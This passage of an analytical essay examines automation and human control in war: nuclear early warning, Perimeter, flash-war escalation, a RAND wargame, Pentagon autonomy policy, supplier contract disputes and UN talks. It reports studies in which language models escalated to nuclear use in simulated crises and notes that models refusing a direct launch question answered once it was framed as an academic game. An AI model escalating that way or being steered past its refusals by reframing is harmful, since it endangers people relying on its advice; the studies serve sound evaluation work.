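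Petrov compared the alarm with his own idea of how the Americans would start a war, which the satellites couldn't measure. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had no such independent check. A programmer could have written a rule for the satellite warning system to ignore small attacks until radar confirmed them, but somebody would have had to think of it beforehand.

The case doesn't prove that Petrov prevented a war. He had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors could also have waited for radar confirmation. He later said he had been only about half sure, so another officer might well have passed the alarm on.

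The rarity of real attacks is an even larger problem here than it was for Patriot. Suppose a convincing false alarm occurs once a decade and a real attack has a one in a thousand chance of occurring each year. There would be 100 false alarms for every attack. An automated system that dismissed 99% of the false alarms would still start, on average, one accidental war for every real attack it responded to. These rates are invented, but no plausible test could show that a system's error rate was low enough.

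### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter in the 1980s. Lowther and McGiffin quote David Hoffman's history, *The Dead Hand*, which describes the system as "ultrafast and automated" once the leadership had given the order. Leaders were supposed to activate it only if they feared losing control of their forces.

People who worked on Perimeter have described a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could launch special rockets if the leadership had activated the system, sensors had detected nuclear explosions, and the links to the general staff had failed. These rockets would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. By this account, people still made the final decision, and Soviet leaders had considered but rejected a version without a crew.

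A former commander of Russia's missile forces has said that Perimeter still works and that Russia has improved it. Outsiders don't know whether the present version has a crew. Such a system can reduce the pressure to hurry, because a leader who trusts it to retaliate can wait to see whether a warning is real. Lowther and McGiffin wanted a more ambitious system that would assess the incoming attack and select the response itself.

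### What governments have promised

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain this control when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, the first time the two countries had said so together.

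The Lima statement includes no way to verify compliance, and it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Software could assess the satellite data at minute four and rank the president's options at minute nine without breaking the promise.

The wording is also unclear about pre-authorization. Supporters of an American dead hand could argue that the president had decided in advance. That argument seems a stretch, but the statement doesn't explicitly rule it out.

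### How two fast forces escalate

Two forces can escalate even if neither wants a war. Suppose each side watches the other's readiness and responds to every increase with one that is 20% larger. After 20 responses, the increases are about 38 times the size of the first. If each response is 20% smaller, they shrink to about 1% of the first. Faster responses leave people less time to intervene, though speed doesn't determine whether the increases grow or shrink. With one response a day, leaders have nearly three weeks to notice the pattern and telephone each other. With one every ten seconds, they have just over three minutes.

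White expects warfare to move from deciding to "predict-act", and fears a "flash war" between nuclear powers. In such a war, a faulty sensor would lead one side's software to predict an attack and act first, which would set off the other side's software. He compares this with 6 May 2010, when automated trading wiped roughly a trillion dollars off the American stock market in minutes.

American regulators later traced that crash to an investment firm's program for selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts. The program sold at a pace tied to trading volume and ignored the price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and resold many of them to each other, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Then the exchange's computers paused futures trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and soon recovered most of the loss, and the exchanges cancelled the most absurd share trades.

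The crash is good evidence that programs can do serious damage together even when each works as designed. But the exchange could stop all its futures traders at once, and no similar body could stop both the United States and China. Under White's circuit-breakers, each side would have to pause on its own and trust the other to do the same. The sinking of a ship also can't be reversed the way a trade can be cancelled.

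In other respects a war would be slower than automated trading. Trading programs exchange orders in thousandths of a second, while ships and aircraft take minutes or hours to move. No country is known to let software launch nuclear weapons in response to another's alert. A flash war therefore seems more plausible as the start of a fight between drones, warships or computer networks, which leaders would then have to handle even though nobody had ordered it.

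### RAND's game of thinking machines

RAND, an American research organisation, used a wargame to explore a battle in which every side had AI and autonomous weapons. The game's lead author, Yuna Wong, explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that it was set in a future where China dominated its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance its power. People played the governments and chose how much autonomy to give their machines.

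A summary by Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation recounts the moves in the simulated crisis. Japan and the United States held an exercise near disputed islands with their ships' missile defences set to fully automatic. China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the Americans. When the blockade failed, China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed cargo ship, then shot down uncrewed aircraft hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine.

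These were the first deaths, and Wong recalled that they "really raised the temperature". China fired missiles at the allied fleet, which withdrew with casualties. When the game ended, the American side was considering an attack on China's aircraft carriers.

RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. Judging by the moves, misunderstanding mattered at least as much. The Americans couldn't interpret the lone destroyer, and China may have thought that destroying machines was a low-risk way to apply pressure. RAND also expected machines to be worse than people at recognising signals of de-escalation.

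RAND thought escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and machines did most of the fighting. Japan and the United States played roughly this way, while China did the opposite. But the more cautious arrangement let China set the pace, so a government may not choose it. This was one game with conventional weapons, and different players might have stopped at the blockade.

### Language models in simulated crises

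Researchers soon began using language models as the players in simulated crises. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that most of the models they tested escalated, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models in both studies are long obsolete. Drinkall's 2025 games used newer models but mainly measured which targets they chose.

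Payne's simulation, published in February 2026, had three models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions, from surrender to full nuclear war. They also announced what they would do, and could lie. Occasionally the game replaced a choice with a more extreme one, and only the side that had made the choice knew it was an accident.

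Each model made 14 appearances, counting both sides of the game against itself.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached or passed the level of tactical nuclear use | 12 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Reached or passed the threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 9 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Reached full nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Won against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
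| Won against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most when the game had a deadline. It reached the tactical nuclear level in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight appearances with a deadline. It reached full nuclear war twice, both times by accident, because the game raised its already extreme choice to the top of the scale, whereas Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately.

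Payne reports that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. That figure may be too high, because his scale ranks a threat of strategic attack above the use of a tactical weapon, so the count could include games in which a model only threatened a strategic attack. The models were still aggressive. Rivals backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves, and no model chose any of the eight available concessions.

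The rules probably encouraged this. The side that escalated more gained territory, and a side that was losing on the final turn had little reason to hold back. The deadlines were counted in turns rather than minutes, so the games tested how models behave when they have a last chance, not whether they make worse decisions in a hurry. Payne acknowledges that the effect of the deadlines is hard to isolate because they came with particular scenarios, and that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

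Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, used a much larger and simpler test. They put 151 scenarios to eight models, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 responses. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, no model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2% of responses. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

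The two results are closer than they look. A game in Payne's tournament involved about 31 choices, counting both sides. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it, so a rate that seems reassuringly low for one question can be alarming over a long crisis. The rest of the difference probably comes from the rules and from the models reacting to each other.

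The benchmark's more worrying finding is that the models' answers were unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model gave nuclear answers in some runs and non-nuclear answers in others. Consistency didn't guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model but also chose nuclear use most often.

Small changes in the set-up also affect how models respond. Jensen and colleagues found that models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in policy, but an effect of language is harder to justify. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) changed only the language of a nuclear-launch game for nine models, and some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in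 English. Several models had refused to answer a direct question about launching, but all nine played when the decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

These simulations can expose weaknesses that a buyer should look for before connecting a model to a headquarters, but they can't estimate the chance of a nuclear war. Neither fear nor real consequences influenced the models' choices, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. A better test of a model's advice would have experienced people handle the same crisis with and without it. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* used a similar randomised design in 2023, but it varied what human players knew about a rival's AI, not the advice they received.

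### Buying time with better information

O'Brien rejected the automated launch system but wanted much more automation in intelligence. In 1962 the United States photographed the Soviet ship *Aleksandrovsk* at a nuclear storage port and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts didn't connect the photographs until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended. Before then, American commanders had been planning to bomb and invade an island that probably held nuclear warheads. Software that matched the photographs could have warned them in time.

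Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) reached a similar view in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required. They recommended earlier warning of an enemy's preparations and suggested displays that would help a president understand the situation sooner. Days of warning before an attack are far more useful than a faster computer once the attack has begun. But if the warning software mistakes an exercise for preparations, leaders on both sides could spend those days alarming each other.

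Chambers and colleagues wanted to keep the option of a prompt launch because giving it up might weaken deterrence. But two of their three main recommendations had little to do with faster machines. One was to prepare the senior advisers who would be on the call, since Blair notes that some fail to join in time even in exercises. The other was to make the forces and their communications better able to survive an attack, so that a president who doubted a warning could wait for radar confirmation, or even for the first explosion.

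## Rules on human judgment: the Pentagon, its AI suppliers and the United Nations

The nuclear promises cover a single decision. Decisions about conventional weapons are far more frequent, and the Pentagon has had a written policy on them since November 2012, when Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09 (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*). The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the first version. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026).

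### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The 2023 version requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The wording is the same as in 2012, and American diplomats have made it central to their position at the United Nations, according to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank. Neither version explains what "appropriate" means. Human Rights Watch (2023) thought the Pentagon had missed a chance to clarify it, and the Arms Control Association made a similar complaint.

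The vagueness is defensible because the same sentence has to cover a ship's gun that must fire within seconds and a bomber strike planned over days, and any fixed minimum of human involvement would be wrong for one of them. But the vagueness also means that nobody can show that a 20-second review breaks the rule.

Other, more specific requirements say that testers have to try the weapon against an enemy that adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. Its display must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the machine will take. A display like that might have saved the pilot of the F/A-18 that a Patriot shot down in 2003.

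The strictest rules apply to autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated them. A weapon counts as autonomous even if a supervisor can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a specific group, such as one formation of tanks, but not a class of targets, such as any tank of a given model.

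Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that it accounts for risks to bystanders, and that lawyers have reviewed it. If engineers later change the algorithms or the intended targets substantially, the weapon needs a new review. The deputy secretary can waive the whole process in cases of "urgent military need". *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a provision drafted by Congress, would require notice of such waivers.

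Many systems don't need the senior review, and some fall outside the directive altogether. Applied to examples from earlier wars, the 2023 text gives these results:

| Example | Category | Design and testing rules apply? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that homes in on a truck its pilot chose | Semi-autonomous weapon | Yes | No |
| Patriot in automatic mode, defending a base against missiles | Supervised defensive weapon | Yes | No |
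| Drone sent to attack any howitzer it finds in an area | Autonomous weapon | Yes | Yes, twice |
| Sea mine | Excluded | No | No |
| Maven recommending a target | Not a weapon system | No | No |

These readings of the text are not Pentagon rulings. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the department has disclosed little about how it has applied the directive to particular weapons. The review is a procedure rather than a ban, since the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

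The Patriot row is awkward, given that system's mistakes in 2003. The shortage of time in missile defence explains why the machine must be able to fire by itself, but not why officials should skip a review that takes place years before any attack. Long experience with such defences is probably a better reason to skip it, although Patriot's record suggests that serious faults can persist despite experience.

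### Why target software falls outside

The directive doesn't cover Maven because Maven doesn't fire weapons. It excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so its rules on testing and displays don't apply to software that only recommends targets. Other rules, including the law of war, still apply.

Bringing Maven under the directive would change less than one might expect, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon explicitly allows software to find, track, identify and prioritise targets, as long as an operator decides which ones to select. The definition does not specify how long the operator must look or what evidence they must see, so an officer who accepts the top target on a list after a glance has still selected it.

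CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software-driven kill chain as a weapon system under a new definition. The testing rules would then at least apply to the software. But if pressing a button still counted as "selecting" a target, the software would remain semi-autonomous and would not need the senior review. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* calls for a more modest update.

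A week after Trump's order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth to ask how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons or by "targeting recommendations" from decision-support systems (Gallego, 2026). He worried that a 90-day deadline left too little time to analyse the risks. He also pointed out that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded system into killing civilians in an allied country, in the hope that the ally would then close its bases or airspace to American forces. This argument is useful because it gives commanders a military reason to want the safeguards, even if they care little about the directive.

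### "Speed wins"

Five months before Trump's order, on 9 January, Hegseth signed an AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026) in which he called military AI a race where "speed wins". He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He ordered staff to have the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. Exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI face a budget review.

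He also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. His list of possible "blockers" includes testing, certification, contracting and hiring. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes a speech in which he promised "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress". Read literally, the board's power could extend to parts of Directive 3000.09, which is department policy rather than statute. However, the directive itself says that only the deputy secretary can waive the senior review.

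Hegseth has a point about replacing models quickly, because they have improved so fast that a year-old one may make many mistakes its successor wouldn't. Keeping the old one in service is a risk too. But a new model can fail where the old one didn't. If testers need three weeks to examine it, a 30-day deadline leaves nine days for security checks, installation and training, and the work starts again with the next release. That schedule is hard to reconcile with the advice from Richard and colleagues that test results should expire when conditions change.

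The memorandum's measures also favor speed. Project leaders must report how fast they deploy software and how long operations take, and the AI office must also measure usage and "mission impact". Mission impact could include error rates, but Hegseth didn't ask for them by name. A program manager who cuts a targeting cycle from 20 minutes to ten can report that each month, but may have no figure to report for keeping a school off the target list.

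Trump's June order is more balanced. It also calls for rapid adoption, but it requires AI to be reliable and controllable, and it gave officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods. Which of the two documents matters more in practice will depend on whether testers can delay a release when they find something wrong.

### Any lawful use

The January memorandum also changed what the Pentagon expected from its suppliers. Hegseth wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and gave officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

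Anthropic, whose model Claude was part of Maven, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. In February and March 2026 the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions". It labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a term in procurement law for the danger that an adversary will sabotage a system. Anthropic took the matter to court.

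Trump's June order turned the government's side of the argument into general policy. Agencies must make sure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially alter it without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. The order's justification is the chain of command, which runs from voters through civilian leaders to the people who carry out a mission. Under this reasoning, a company's managers have no place in that chain, and a commander shouldn't discover during a battle that they object to it.

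The word "lawful" is the weak point. The directive does not ban any weapon, and the Pentagon can waive or rewrite it. A supplier that dropped its own limit on fully autonomous weapons would be relying mainly on a rule that its customer controls. The June order similarly forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which leaves open how much surveillance the law allows. A lawful use can still be a bad idea for a particular product, and the company that trained the model may know better than the buyer how often it mistakes a tractor for a howitzer.

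The two sides' best arguments are partly about different things. A supplier that can switch off software during a war endangers the troops using it, but one that states before signing what the product may not do gives the buyer time to go elsewhere. The Pentagon could therefore forbid remote shutdown and still accept limits stated in advance. This compromise would work less well if every leading company insisted on the same limits, because a few firms would then be setting military policy. It would also work less well where the model enforces a limit by refusing a request, since a refusal in the field looks much like a shutdown to the user.

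Anthropic's two limits, as reported, didn't cover the kind of work done by Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting system. A weapon isn't fully autonomous if a person approves each target, however brief the approval. The most public argument so far about AI and human control in war was therefore about a use that Maven doesn't involve.

### Two more years in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted them to start negotiating binding rules by the end of 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed doing so at the conference that ended on 21 November.

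Countries at the UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). About 100 countries had backed binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a text that all the others support. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, had reported in September that diplomats expected trouble from the United States and Russia.

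One diplomat from a country that wants new law called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse". That seems fair, because Russia could have ended the talks, and the experts now at least have a task and a date. But the countries building most of these weapons have accepted no limit in the meantime.

China's position has long been less clear. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) notes that China publicly supported a ban in 2018 but defined the banned weapons by criteria so implausible that the ban would have covered almost no weapon anyone was likely to build.

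They also describe a change in the UN expert group's vocabulary. After years of talks centred on "meaningful human control", the group now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new phrase is closer to the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" and has the same weakness, because each government can decide what is appropriate in its own context. A treaty on weapons that select their own targets would probably not cover software that recommends targets to a person, unless the drafters deliberately included it.

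### A command for drones

While the diplomats were negotiating, the Pentagon was reorganising to use more of these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each service will set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

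Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on a one-page memo of 30 November that sets the command's timetable. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to begin operating by 1 October. A new command of this rank needs legislation. If Congress doesn't pass it, Hegseth is expected to delegate powers he already has, according to the memo.

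Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", which would presumably include buying equipment and training people to use it. Combining the two could improve safety, because the officers who see a drone fail would be close to those who order the next version. It could also weaken safety, because the command exists to field large numbers of drones quickly, and its success will depend on getting them through a review that can stop them. The milestones Vincent lists cover career fields, legislation and the commander's nomination, but not that review.

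### A target approved in 20 seconds

Suppose that software marks a vehicle as a missile launcher, an analyst looks at the picture for 20 seconds and approves a strike, and an aircraft destroys the vehicle. Officers described reviews of about this length in Gaza. People who want to keep humans in charge of such decisions have proposed standards that differ on whether this strike would be acceptable.

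The simplest rule is that a person must approve every strike. The 20-second approval meets it because an identifiable officer said yes. The rule is easy to write into a contract or a treaty, and a log can show whether staff followed it. It also makes it harder for a commander to blame the machine. Its great weakness is that it requires an approval but not a real chance to refuse. An analyst who sees only the picture that the software has already classified may be adding only a signature. People also approved the strike on the school in Minab. The rule can't apply to missile defence, where a ship could be sunk while its crew waits for approval.

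Meaningful human control is meant to prevent people from approving attacks as a formality. It has no agreed definition, but most versions require that the person understood the situation and had the time and the means to stop the attack. Whether 20 seconds was enough for the launcher strike therefore depends on what the analyst already knew and could tell from the picture. If the analyst had watched the vehicle for an hour and seen it raise a missile, 20 seconds was plenty. If the analyst had only just received the picture and couldn't tell a launcher from a decoy or a fuel truck, another five minutes with the same picture might not have helped much.

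Hepworth and colleagues object that this standard assumes rather simple machines and a person who micromanages them. They are right that one operator can't meaningfully control each of 50 drones, but the objection is weaker when the target is a building and the staff have had years to check it. A more serious problem is who decides whether control was meaningful. A headquarters under pressure will tend to judge its own reviews adequate, and an outsider reading the log sees the same 20-second review whether or not control was meaningful. Planting known errors among the recommendations would help, as it would in the Air Force's experiments, but no government has agreed to such a test. If analysts approved 90 of 100 planted errors, nobody could call their control meaningful.

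Hepworth and colleagues, who mostly work at Australian universities, propose "meaningful human command" instead. They start from mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army. A commander explains the purpose of an operation and the result wanted, sets limits and an acceptable level of risk, and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues would extend this to machines, with people setting the intent and watching how the operation develops instead of controlling single actions.

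Under this standard the 20 seconds hardly matter. An inspector would look at what the commander decided beforehand, such as which vehicles the force could attack, in which area, what level of confidence the software had to reach, and when the operation should stop. A strike could pass without anyone having looked at the picture if the commander had settled those questions carefully, but it would fail even after an hour's review if the order was just to hit as many launchers as possible. The advantage over the other two standards is that this one puts responsibility on the person who set the terms. By the officers' account, many of the important decisions in Gaza were of this kind, such as the threshold score and the number of civilians the army would accept killing. A commander who accepts one wrong target in 50 should have to say that this means accepting 20 wrong strikes if the software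 proposes 1,000.

Mission command is hard to apply to machines because it depends on a subordinate who will, for example, hold fire on a school bus without a written rule about buses. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, marking several mission-command principles in their table as both "Yes and No" for machines, depending on the context. Language models have narrowed the gap because they can interpret an order much more sensibly than older software could. But even a clear intent can't correct a false fact. The commanders who bombed Minab presumably had a clear enough intent, to destroy a naval base, but their records were out of date.
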